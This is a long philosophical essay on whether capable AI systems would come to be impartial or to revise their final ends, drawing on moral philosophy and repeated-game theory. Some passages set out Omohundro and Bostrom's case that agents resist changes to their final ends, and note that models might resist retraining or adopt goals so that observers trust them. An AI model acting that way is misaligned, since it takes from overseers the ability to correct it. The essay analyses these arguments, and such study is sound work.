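- Selfishness works out best for everyone, perhaps through market competition. Then the egoist really values the good of all, and selfishness is only a means to it.
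- The egoist just prefers this principle. Then his preference is one among many, and the group should weigh it along with the rest.
- The principle is true whatever anyone prefers. Then the egoist owes an explanation of what such truths are and how anyone could know them.

Singer makes the same replies to people who defend rules such as "never lie" regardless of the consequences.

Singer's argument assumes impartiality at two points. A disaster for the group is an objection only for someone who cares what happens to the group. The argument also weighs the egoist's preference equally with everyone else's, which the egoist refuses to do. Singer says he is asking what morality a group should choose, and he leaves the question of what is rational for an individual to a later chapter. Even if he is right about groups, an agent that doesn't need the group's agreement could ignore the group's code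 without reasoning incorrectly.

Justification within a group also does not protect outsiders. Singer quotes a biblical law that every Israelite could accept, which forbids Israelites to enslave one another but lets them buy slaves from the surrounding nations. He thinks reasoning tends to carry people past such limits, and compares it to an escalator that is hard to leave after stepping on. In 1790 France abolished the law that barred foreigners from inheriting property. The Napoleonic Code soon restricted the new right to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well, and France removed that restriction in 1819.

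Singer expects standards of conduct to tend towards impartiality wherever there are rational, social beings, even in a remote galaxy. This is a prediction about how reasoners develop, so it could be true even if partial reasoners never contradict themselves. That makes it a stronger objection to premise 2 than his logical argument. But he allows that the forces against this tendency might be much stronger elsewhere, and his mechanism requires beings that have to defend their conduct to one another. Researchers have to measure whether more capable people or AI systems are fairer.

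### Nagel and Gewirth on other people's reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that indifference to other people conflicts with believing that they are real. Suppose Ann's headache gives her a reason to get rid of it. We can generalise this to say either that everyone has a reason to relieve their own headaches, or that everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's. Nagel called the first sort of reason subjective and the second objective. He argued that every genuine reason must be objective, because someone who acts only on subjective reasons fails to see herself as one person among others who are equally real. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas 2026) describes this as a charge of implicit solipsism.

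In Korsgaard's terms, Nagel moves from what is good for someone to what is good absolutely. The universal egoist rejects this move. He can agree that Bob's headache hurts Bob as much as Ann's hurts Ann, and that it gives Bob an equally strong reason to relieve it. He denies only that it gives Ann a reason to relieve it. Nicholas Sturgeon criticised Nagel's argument in 1974, and Nagel gave it up. Powell maintains in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail.

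Thomas, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to defend Nagel's conclusion. He imagines an impersonal being that knows every fact about A and B, including the fact that each feels like himself. It controls both their bodies and has no reason to favour either of them. Then it enters A's mind. Thomas argues that the thought "I am A" gives the being no new information, since it already knew that A feels like A. He concludes that, having learned nothing, it can't have gained a reason to put A first.

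The egoist can accept that the jump provides no information. He can say that A had a reason to promote A's happiness all along, and that the impersonal being already knew this but had no such reason, because it wasn't A. Thomas also distinguishes having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally from merely having no reason to favour anyone. He argues only for the latter, and an agent with no reason to favour anyone might not help anyone.

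Singer gave a similar answer when Carroll asked him about people who think the right thing is whatever benefits them. He said that they are missing the fact that others are like them, or not giving it weight. Someone who doesn't realise that a stranger is in pain lacks knowledge that a more capable agent might acquire, but someone who knows and doesn't care may have no false beliefs to correct.

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from the claim that anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth pursuing. Nobody can pursue purposes without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Gewirth infers that she must claim a right to them, since otherwise she would have to accept that others may take away what she can't do without. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so by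 universalizability every other such agent has the same right.

The last step of Gewirth's argument only requires treating like cases alike. He goes beyond consistency earlier, when he moves from "I need my freedom" to "I have a right to my freedom", which implies that other people have a duty not to interfere. An egoist can refuse to make that move while still defending her own freedom and agreeing that everyone else has reason to defend theirs. Similarly, two patients who both need the last dose of a medicine can each recognise the other's need without thinking that either has a duty to give way. Gewirth would say that an agent who claims no right must accept interference. But the egoist can refuse to accept it, in the sense of resisting it, without thinking that it wrongs her.

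Even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would establish only equal rights to the basic conditions of action. Robbie could respect those rights and still favour Harriet in the queue.

### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick, a late nineteenth-century utilitarian, found that he could not refute egoism. Pursuing one's own good seemed to him just as rational as pursuing the good of all. He called this the dualism of practical reason. When the two aims conflict, reason gives no way to decide between them.

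In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They begin with the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were also objectively true.

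Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, explains how de Lazari-Radek and Singer use an evolutionary argument against egoism. We would expect natural selection to produce a belief that we should put ourselves and our relatives first, so the fact that people hold this belief is no evidence that it is true. But a belief that we should do what is best for everyone seems to reduce an individual's chances of reproducing, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute it to reason. They suggest that the abilities that make up reasoning could not efficiently evolve separately, so creatures able to solve practical problems also became able to do advanced mathematics and grasp moral truths.

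If reasoning is a package, premise 2 is affected, because a system trained to be good at mathematics might also come to recognise the impartial principle, even though the principle never improved its score. Railton's suggestion, reported by Dung, that ethical and other understanding have a common source has the same implication. But the package is a hypothesis about which abilities evolution could separate in our ancestors without reducing their fitness, and applying it to the training of AI systems would need separate evidence. Even a system that recognised the principle might have no motive to follow it.

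Hauskeller objects that if people come to believe the impartial principle as a by-product of a general ability to reason, we can explain their belief without supposing that the principle is true. He also thinks that a person who wants to survive can rationally look after herself first, whether or not it is objectively true that she ought to.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that egoism withstands the evolutionary argument at least as well as impartiality does. Natural selection should favour a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, so it is unlikely to have produced pure egoism, which tells a parent to give her children's welfare no weight of its own. And if some bias towards oneself is useful for survival, that alone doesn't discredit egoism, just as the usefulness of arithmetic for survival doesn't discredit arithmetic.

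De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point out that thinkers in many traditions, from Judaism to Confucianism, arrived at some principle of benevolence. Crisp answers that those principles mostly concern roles and reciprocity and differ greatly from utilitarianism. An egoist could equally point out that the same traditions approve of some self-love.

Crisp has nevertheless become less sympathetic to egoism. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings throw away value for no reason, and another where they sacrifice their own good for others and put no weight on whose good it is. The beings on the first planet strike him as more clearly irrational. He also suspects that egoism depends on a view of the self that may be wrong, because a person may be nothing more than a series of connected experiences. These are serious reasons to doubt egoism, but they concern value and personal identity.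 If Crisp is right, the egoist is mistaken about what matters but may still be entirely consistent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the question a mathematical form in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so that we can represent them with utilities. An observer, who might be a government or an AI system, ranks outcomes for the whole group, and this ranking satisfies the axioms too. Harsanyi added a Pareto condition, which in its simplest form requires the observer to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. He proved that the observer's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two people, with utilities u₁ and u₂ and weights a₁ and a₂, it has the form

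W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂.

An example shows why the observer's utility has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Let outcome X give two people utilities of (10, 0), and let Y give them (6, 8). A fair coin toss between X and Y has expected utilities of (8, 4). Suppose a third outcome, Z, gives them (8, 4) for certain. Both people are indifferent between Z and the coin toss, so the observer must be as well. An observer who maximises expected utility values the toss exactly halfway between X and Y, and so must value Z halfway between them too. The same reasoning for other outcomes and odds shows that only a weighted sum is possible.

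The theorem doesn't say what the weights are, and different weights give different rankings of X and Y:

| Weights (first person, second person) | Value of X | Value of Y | Observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 | 14 | Y |
| (1, 0.5) | 10 | 10 | either |
| (1, 0.1) | 10 | 6.8 | X |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 6 | X |

Each of these observers is coherent, including the last, who ignores the second person completely. A stronger Pareto condition would exclude that observer. It requires the observer to prefer an option whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The second person's weight must then be more than zero, but it could be a millionth. With so little weight, she would hardly ever get her way unless the first person was nearly indifferent. She might get Y by bargaining if she had something to offer or threaten, but that would depend on her bargaining power,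 not on the observer's consistency.

Deriving equal weights requires a further condition, anonymity. If we swap the two people's positions in X, (10, 0) becomes (0, 10), and anonymity requires the observer to rank the two outcomes equally. With weights of (1, 0.1), X is worth 10 and the swapped outcome is worth 1. The two are worth the same only if the weights are equal.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by having the observer choose as if he had an equal chance of being each person. X is then worth 5 to him and Y is worth 7, so he chooses Y. But an observer who knows he is the first person can coherently refuse to reason as if he didn't know. Assuming equal chances already assumes the impartiality that the argument is supposed to establish.

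A common objection is that the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we divide all the second person's utilities by 10, they represent the same preferences, but Y is now (6, 0.8). With weights of (1, 1), Y is worth 6.8 and X is worth 10, so the observer chooses X instead of Y. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes a common unit, and people's choices between lotteries don't determine one. Anonymity has the same problem, because swapping 10 units between two people makes sense only if the units are the same size.

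In the interview with Carroll, Singer replied that everyone makes such comparisons. If most of a group of friends love spicy food but one can't eat it, they weigh his dislike against the others' enjoyment when they choose a restaurant. Carroll answered that people often act as if something were real when it isn't, and Singer agreed. Rough comparisons may well be good enough for choosing a restaurant, but an AI system that served several people would need a standard for making them, and the coherence axioms don't supply one.

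### Which differences are relevant

Consistency does limit how an agent can treat people differently. If a hospital's system changes its decision about who gets the last bed when somebody swaps the patients' names, then to be consistent it has to correct one of the decisions or identify a relevant difference. Training can reward this kind of consistency when a task has a correct answer. If the correct diagnosis depends only on symptoms, a model influenced by the patient's name will get some diagnoses wrong.

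But a system can also meet the demand by declaring the difference relevant. In an objection that LeMasters discusses, Don Locke imagines a man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter who holds that persons named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. Locke says that dismissing the name as morally irrelevant would "import a moral element into an argument supposed to be purely logical". Nimrod has already met the logical requirement, which is to offer some reason.

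LeMasters answers that Hare never set out to decide which reasons are legitimate. Hare's test is whether Nimrod would still accept rule by Nimrods if someone else had the name and he were the one being ruled. The test would embarrass many people in Nimrod's position, but it works only if Nimrod agrees to take it and dislikes the result, so a fanatical believer in rule by Nimrods would pass.

The same is true of more ordinary distinctions. One hospital might allocate beds by medical need, and another might put citizens ahead of foreigners regardless of their condition. An auditor who swapped the patients' names could find and correct lapses in both systems. Each hospital would then apply its rule without exception, and a critically ill foreigner would get the last bed at the first hospital and be turned away from the second.

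## Whether reason can criticise final ends, and whether revising them pays

Premise 2 also covers revisability of ends, which assumes that reason can criticise final ends. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought it couldn't. He wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hume took reason to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. In his view, desires don't represent the world as beliefs do, so they can't be false and reason can't correct them.

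Hume does allow criticism of beliefs about means. Suppose a driver wants to reach Memphis and wrongly believes that a certain road goes there. We can correct the belief, and he will take another road, but we can't argue him out of wanting to go to Memphis.

Taken strictly, this view also excuses people who ignore their own ends. John Broome imagines himself in a burning hotel. He intends to live and knows that the open window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. The singer has no false belief, so Hume would have to say that he makes no mistake of reason. Many self-described Humeans hold a milder view, that an agent ought to do whatever best satisfies its strongest desires. They can criticise someone who smokes despite wanting to be healthy more than wanting a cigarette. They still can't criticise an end that fits everything else the agent wants.

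### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit meant his hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, as a counterexample to views of this kind. The man chooses an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about the pain, himself or the calendar. If rationality only required choices to fit one's desires and the facts, his choice would be rational. Parfit thinks it obviously isn't, and concludes that rationality must require more than this.

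But Parfit's man isn't fully coherent over time, because on Tuesday itself he minds pain as much as anyone. Suppose a clinic has booked his operation for Wednesday. On Monday he pays a dollar to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another dollar to move it back to Wednesday, and on Wednesday he pays a third to postpone it until the following Tuesday. The clinic can keep collecting money from him every week unless he learns to look ahead. He could stop the losses either by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by ceasing to mind pain on Tuesdays at all.

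The philosopher Sharon Street defends a character of the second sort. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her case. Her character, Indy, has an odd constitution that detaches him from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He doesn't mind Tuesday pain before, during or after it. When we imagine him in detail, he seems strange but not clearly irrational. Street calls people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks that what matters to a person depends on that person's own values, and so that Indy isn't making a mistake.

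The post replies that Indy may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case it is sensible for him to schedule pain for that day. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. To test whether he cares about the calendar itself, the post imagines a machine that could either give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, including a false belief that it is Wednesday, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

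The reply shows that Indy is a poor example of indifference to Tuesdays, but the charge that someone who takes the first option is irrational still relies on intuition. Street can ask what he has got wrong, and his critic can't point to a false belief or a bad inference. Bostrom's point that such a man could still plan well matters more for premise 2, because it means that if he is irrational, becoming a better planner won't change that.

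### From the means-end norm to other norms

Rationalists, who think that reason makes demands of its own, have an argument against Humeans that doesn't rely on strange examples. It starts from means-end coherence, which most Humeans accept. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, sets it out before attacking it:

1. Humeans say that every "ought" gets its authority from some desire.
2. Most of them also say that people ought to take the means to their ends.
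3. This "ought" applies to people whatever they desire, so its authority doesn't come from any particular desire.
4. Reason therefore makes at least one demand by itself, and Humeans have lost their general objection to others, such as Kant's moral law.

A Humean might answer that everyone has a further desire to take the means to their ends. But some people might lack this desire, and the norm is supposed to apply to them too. The encyclopedia describes another difficulty, adapted from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Suppose a student intends to pass an exam and believes that she must study, but doesn't intend to study. Giving her the further end of doing what her ends require won't help, because she will ignore the means to that end just as she ignores the means to her others.

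Finlay replies that reason doesn't demand even means-end coherence. A real demand of reason has to pass two tests. It must be possible to violate it, and nobody should be able to challenge it reasonably. He tries several versions of the norm:

- **Take the means to whatever you desire.** People can violate this, but it is unreasonable. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by theft, it tells him to steal.
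- **Take the means or stop desiring the end.** This is still unreasonable. Someone who values world peace, and believes that only mass slaughter could achieve it, would have to stop valuing peace.
- **Intend the means you believe necessary or stop intending the end.** Finlay accepts that this is reasonable, but he argues that nobody can violate it. Intending an end already involves being set to do what one believes it requires.

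Finlay considers a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay thinks the smoker has dropped his intention to quit, at least for now, even if he still wishes he could. We might instead think that the smoker still intends to quit and is ignoring the means. Finlay's explanation fits Broome's singer less well, because Finlay would have to say that the singer no longer intends to live or has lost sight of the danger, and Broome's description rules out both.

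Rationalists may well be right that people can violate the norm. But their argument would only remove an objection to other norms of reason. It would not show that revisability is one of them, or that other norms improve performance. For example, a model that repairs programs can pass its tests without considering whether the programs are worth repairing.

### Korsgaard's agents and Enoch's shmagent

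In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard argues that anyone who accepts the means-end norm must also accept some principle that directs us to adopt certain ends. Without such a principle, on her view, nothing can require us to take the means to those ends.

Korsgaard's argument depends on a distinction between wanting an end and willing it. To will an end is to commit to it as a kind of law for oneself. She describes a woman who resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If fear, idleness or gloom defeated all her resolutions, the woman would never really will anything. She would be moved by one desire after another, and no agent would exist apart from those desires. Korsgaard concludes that agents have to govern themselves by principles that hold across occasions. She thinks this reasoning leads to Kant's moral law.

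The encyclopedia reports the objection that this gives people a reason to avoid constant failure but not to avoid any single failure. Finlay compares it to advice to brush one's teeth, which a person can ignore for a night without much harm. A further problem is which principles an agent must have. A miser who has saved every possible penny for forty years governs himself by a stable principle. He seems as unified an agent as anyone, though he has never reconsidered his love of money.

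*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) asks why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim agency is supposed to require. When told that it isn't really acting, the shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." Similarly, someone who pushes chess pieces around without trying to checkmate anyone isn't playing chess, but the rules of chess don't give him a reason to start.

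Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether the game is worth playing, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether agency is worthwhile, because only agents weigh reasons. She can suspend her agency for the night by taking a sleeping pill, but she does so by carrying out a plan. A shmagent that joins the argument has therefore already accepted the standards it claims to reject.

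*New Shmagency Worries* (2019) grants that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but argues that this ignores shmagents who are already outside agency and considering whether to enter it. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that Korsgaard's side doesn't need to give anyone a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

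Ferrero's reply may protect the authority of agency's standards, but it doesn't show what a capable AI system will be like. He allows that beings wholly indifferent to those standards can exist and denies only that they can take part in the argument. A developer could still build one. Ferrero also sets aside whether any substantive norms follow from agency, and some critics think agency involves too little to support them. If being an agent requires only planning and responding to the reasons one recognises, a system could be an agent and never question its final ends.

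### When changing an end pays

Even if criticism of final ends can succeed, an agent that responds to it might do worse than one that doesn't. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that agents usually have reason to keep their final ends. Suppose an agent wants to preserve old books and expects to save 1,000 of them over the next ten years. If it were changed to collect stamps instead, it would save none. By its present standards, the change would mean 1,000 fewer books saved and no gain, because the agent doesn't yet care about stamps. This is true even if stamps are in fact more worth collecting.

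Bostrom allows some exceptions. Storing a complicated goal uses resources, so an agent might adopt a simpler one. If others can see an agent's goals, it might adopt goals that lead those observers to trust it. In both cases the agent changes its goal because the new one is useful to have, not because the old one was a mistake. An agent might also have a final end about its own ends, such as wanting whatever it would want after careful reflection. This agent would have reason to protect its openness to criticism.

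The philosophers Elijah Millgram and Henry Richardson see more value in revising ends. Millgram argues that we learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as we learn facts. A law student might be bored by her courses but absorbed by her evenings volunteering at a clinic. She couldn't have worked this out from her earlier aims, because she had never thought about clinics. If she refused to question her ambition to be a lawyer, she might spend thirty years in a job she dislikes.

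Richardson argues that people reason about final ends by making vague ones more specific. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan uses an example like Richardson's. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only option is a salad and thinks it would be nice. She comes to want the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian. In Sylvan's other example, someone who intends to respect a housemate's privacy decides to knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to in this situation. The ability to fill in vague ends helps with tasks, since instructions are rarely complete. A model asked to write a readable summary has to decide what would make that summary readable, but it can do so without asking whether readability is worth pursuing.

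Whether an agent benefits from changing an end can depend on whether the end was final or only a stand-in for something else. Consider a tutoring program that aims to get a pupil through as many pages of exercises as possible in ten weeks. Each week, the pupil completes 40 pages and learns one new skill with drills, or completes 25 pages and learns three with discussion. The program discovers these rates after two weeks of drills. It can continue with drills, or give up its aim of maximising pages and use discussion for the remaining eight weeks.

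| What the program does | Pages completed | Skills learned |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps drilling | 400 | 10 |
| Switches to discussion | 280 | 26 |

If the program's final end was learning, and it counted pages only as a sign of learning, switching gains it 16 skills. It has revised only its idea of how to pursue that end. If pages were its final end, switching loses it 120 pages and gains it nothing it values, even if it correctly predicts that the pupil would learn more from discussion.

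When revising an end clearly benefits the agent, the end tends to be a stand-in for some further end. A defender of Omohundro and Bostrom could say that the law student always wanted absorbing work, and that being a lawyer was only her guess at how to get it. Millgram can answer that she had no such settled aim before her evenings at the clinic. Agents with limited knowledge often can't tell which of their ends are stand-ins, so they benefit from being open to revising most of them. Premise 2 has to allow for this benefit, but the benefit doesn't extend to an end that an agent knows to be final.

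Training rewards a high score from the checker, which may differ from success by the agent's own standards. If the checker counts pages, switching to discussion lowers the program's score from 400 to 280, so training discourages the switch even if the developer wanted the pupil to learn. If the checker tests skills, training encourages the switch. The program doesn't get a higher score in either case for asking whether those skills are worth teaching.

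Language models benefit from taking up new aims because each user wants something different. A model that kept trying to fix the last user's program when the next user asked for a poem would score badly. But this flexibility is a response to instructions, and a model could have it without being open to criticism of its ends. For example, it might never reconsider whether it should do what users ask.

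The argument for preserving ends also assumes that the agent can foresee a change to its ends and act to prevent it. A training algorithm can change a model's ends without the model's agreement, and researchers can measure whether models resist such changes.

### Would a truth-finder be moved by moral truths?

Some moral realists think that capable agents would revise bad ends even if doing so brought no reward. Moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants. They can argue that an AI system able to outwit humanity would know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody establishes such truths by observation alone, so the system would plausibly reach moral truths by reasoning as well. It would realise that suffering is bad and that paperclips are not worth much, and if it were fully rational, it would act on what it knew.

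This argument challenges the orthogonality thesis directly. If it succeeds, revisability doesn't need a performance payoff.

The comparison between ethics and mathematics is weaker than it looks. A mistake in calculus can make a proof fail or a bridge collapse, but a system with bad ends may succeed at everything it attempts. Better reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of ends, but many very different sets of ends are consistent. Skilled philosophers who know the same facts still disagree about ethics. A moral realist can answer that they also disagree about other difficult subjects, and that a much better reasoner might settle those disputes.

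Another version of the argument holds that a system pursuing its goals among people has to predict what they will do. Since people act partly on their moral beliefs, the argument goes, the system has to understand morality and, if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, will come to care about it. But the system can predict people by knowing what they believe, without knowing whether those beliefs are true. For example, a model can predict what an astrologer will tell a Scorpio without accepting astrology.

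The step from knowledge to motivation is the hardest to defend. Dung describes a superintelligence that writes excellent ethics papers but doesn't care about the norms it knows. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever motivation moral knowledge brings. Realists can reply that such agents, like Parfit's hedonist, aren't fully rational. But calling an AI system irrational for ignoring a stranger's pain wouldn't make it worse at achieving its goals.

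Realists therefore need evidence that training a system to find truths also makes it care about moral truths. A developer could create that link by rewarding the system for acting on its moral conclusions. But the system would then learn to act on whatever moral conclusions it reached, including false ones.

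## What game theory says about fairness in repeated dealings

An agent that cheats a partner today may need the same partner tomorrow. If fair dealing helps an agent in the long run, training for capability could reward it. That would cast doubt on premise 2, that impartiality doesn't improve performance. Game theory helps to work out when fair dealing helps the agent and who benefits from it.

Most of this work starts from a two-player social dilemma called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, its inventors, Flood and Dresher, persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with Ann's points first:

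| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in any social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, so players who play once and care only about their own points end up with 1 each.

### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ. Bob cooperates until Ann defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

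If Ann always cooperates, her expected total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. With a 90% chance of another round, Ann expects 20 points from cooperating and 12 from defecting. With a 20% chance, she expects 2.5 from cooperating and 3.25 from defecting, so she defects.

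Players can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which round is the last. If they know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth. Since both will defect in the tenth anyway, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes, gives this argument for defection at every stage.

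So cooperation can raise an agent's own score, and an agent trained on long dealings with partners who retaliate could learn to cooperate. But Ann counts only her own points, so she is no more impartial than Robbie would be if it kept its place in the queue to avoid punishment.

### The folk theorem

Retaliation can sustain many other arrangements. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state a simple version of the general result in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. It starts from any Nash equilibrium of the single game, a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only their own move. If another combination gives every player a higher payoff, players who care enough about the future can sustain it in every round. They play the better combination as long as everyone has done so, and if anyone departs from it, they play the Nash equilibrium forever after.

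Stronger versions allow patterns that change from round to round, and these can be unfair. Suppose Ann proposes that they both cooperate for two rounds, that she defects while Bob cooperates in the third, and that they repeat this pattern indefinitely. If Bob ever departs from it, she will defect in every later round. With a 90% chance of another round each time, the expected totals are roughly as follows.

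| Arrangement | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 20 | 20 |
| Ann exploits Bob in every third round | 23 | 14 |
| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |

Bob does better, given Ann's threat, by going along with the pattern at each point than by defecting. He would prefer equal treatment, but he can't get it by himself. Bob could equally have made the threat, and then Ann would be the one with 14.

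Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game is consistent with equilibrium, even if players make only threats they would carry out. The fact that two agents will meet again is therefore weak evidence about whether they will treat each other fairly.

Agents that meet only once can use other devices. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar theorem for reputation, for mediators who play on behalf of those who delegate to them, and for contracts. For example, Ann and Bob could sign a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay that cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 1 instead of 3, so both would cooperate. But Ann could refuse to sign unless Bob also paid her 0.9 whenever both cooperated. She would get 2.9 and he would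 get 1.1, still more than the 1 he would get without a contract.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem doesn't specify how to play against partners whose strategies are unknown. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod investigated this by inviting specialists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, in which each program played every other. Fourteen people entered, and 62 entered a second tournament after seeing the results of the first. A very simple program, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

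Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, it gets 9 points against a program that always defects, and the defector gets 12. But two tit-for-tat players get 20 each, while two defectors get 10 each. In a tournament with three players of each kind, every tit-for-tat player totals 67 and every defector 56.

Axelrod thought that the repeated prisoner's dilemma helped to explain cooperation in real life, such as the truces between opposing trenches in the First World War. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) doubt that the example fits, because the soldiers had no obvious incentive to shoot first.

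Tit-for-tat looks fair because it applies one rule to all partners, but it scores less than it could against a partner who never retaliates. Over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, tit-for-tat gets 20 points. A program that defected once as a test, and kept defecting if the partner didn't retaliate, would get 30. A learner rewarded for its own score would have an incentive to run that test.

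### How an equal split could evolve

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asks in *Evolution of the Social Contract* why people share equally when nobody has a special claim. In his version of a bargaining game devised by the mathematician John Nash, two people each write down the share of a cake they want. If the claims add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets any. Skyrms points out that almost everyone would claim half, but that self-interest alone doesn't explain this, because any two positive claims that add up to 100% are in equilibrium. If you are going to claim two thirds, for example, the best I can do is claim one third.

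Skyrms then imagines a large population in which individuals meet at random and each always claims a fixed share of the cake. Claims that bring in more cake become more common in the next generation. If everyone claims 60%, they all get nothing because any two claims add up to more than the whole cake, so anyone who claims a little less than 40% will do better. Skyrms calls this the "Darwinian Veil of Ignorance" because the payoffs depend only on which strategies meet, not on who the individuals are. A claim that takes over the whole population has to do well against itself, and claiming half does this best.

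But a population can get stuck before it reaches the equal split. Suppose half its members claim one third and the other half claim two thirds. The modest members always get their third, while the greedy ones get two thirds half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages one third. A newcomer who claims half succeeds only against the modest members, and so averages one quarter. Claiming half therefore can't spread, even though a third of the cake is wasted on average.

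Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, measured how often a population settles on equal division when players split ten dimes. Of 100,000 random starting points, 62,209 led to everyone claiming five, 27,469 to a mixture of players who claim four and players who claim six, and most of the rest to a mixture of three and seven. When they varied the size of the coins, between 57% and 63% of the starting points led to equal division.

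The result was very different when players dealt with neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. This was because players kept the same neighbours. When they copied in the same way but got new, random neighbours every generation, equal division took over in only about 68% of trials.

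Equal division spreads on the grid from the edges of small patches. A player just inside a patch of fair players gets five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40. A player outside who claims six gets nothing from the three fair players it faces and at best six from each of its other five neighbours, or 30. Its fair neighbours on the edge each get 35, so they have no reason to copy the greedy player, and the patch grows.

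Skyrms had also found that equal division almost always wins if players are somewhat more likely than chance to meet their own kind. With a correlation of 0.2, a fair player in a population that is 30% fair meets another fair player 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). D'Arms and colleagues asked why greedy players would meet their own kind more often, since they get nothing when they do. When they let only the fair players seek each other out, the greedy-modest mixture reappeared. When greedy players could also avoid each other, the set of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67%. Reducing players' payoffs for searching enlarged the set by roughly another 13%.

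Alexander replied to this criticism with a spatial model in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*. Which model is more realistic probably depends on whether agents can choose their partners. A villager mostly has to deal with the same neighbours, but a shopping agent that can contact thousands of sellers can look for those who will concede.

The players in these models have no concern for each other. A player that claims half does so because that claim has succeeded before. The models also assume that all players are in the same position, so they don't show what happens when one player is stronger.

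### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested agent can have reason to cooperate even in a single game. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move that brings it the most, so it defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If agents can see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers each get 2 when they play one another, and straightforward maximisers never get more than 1.

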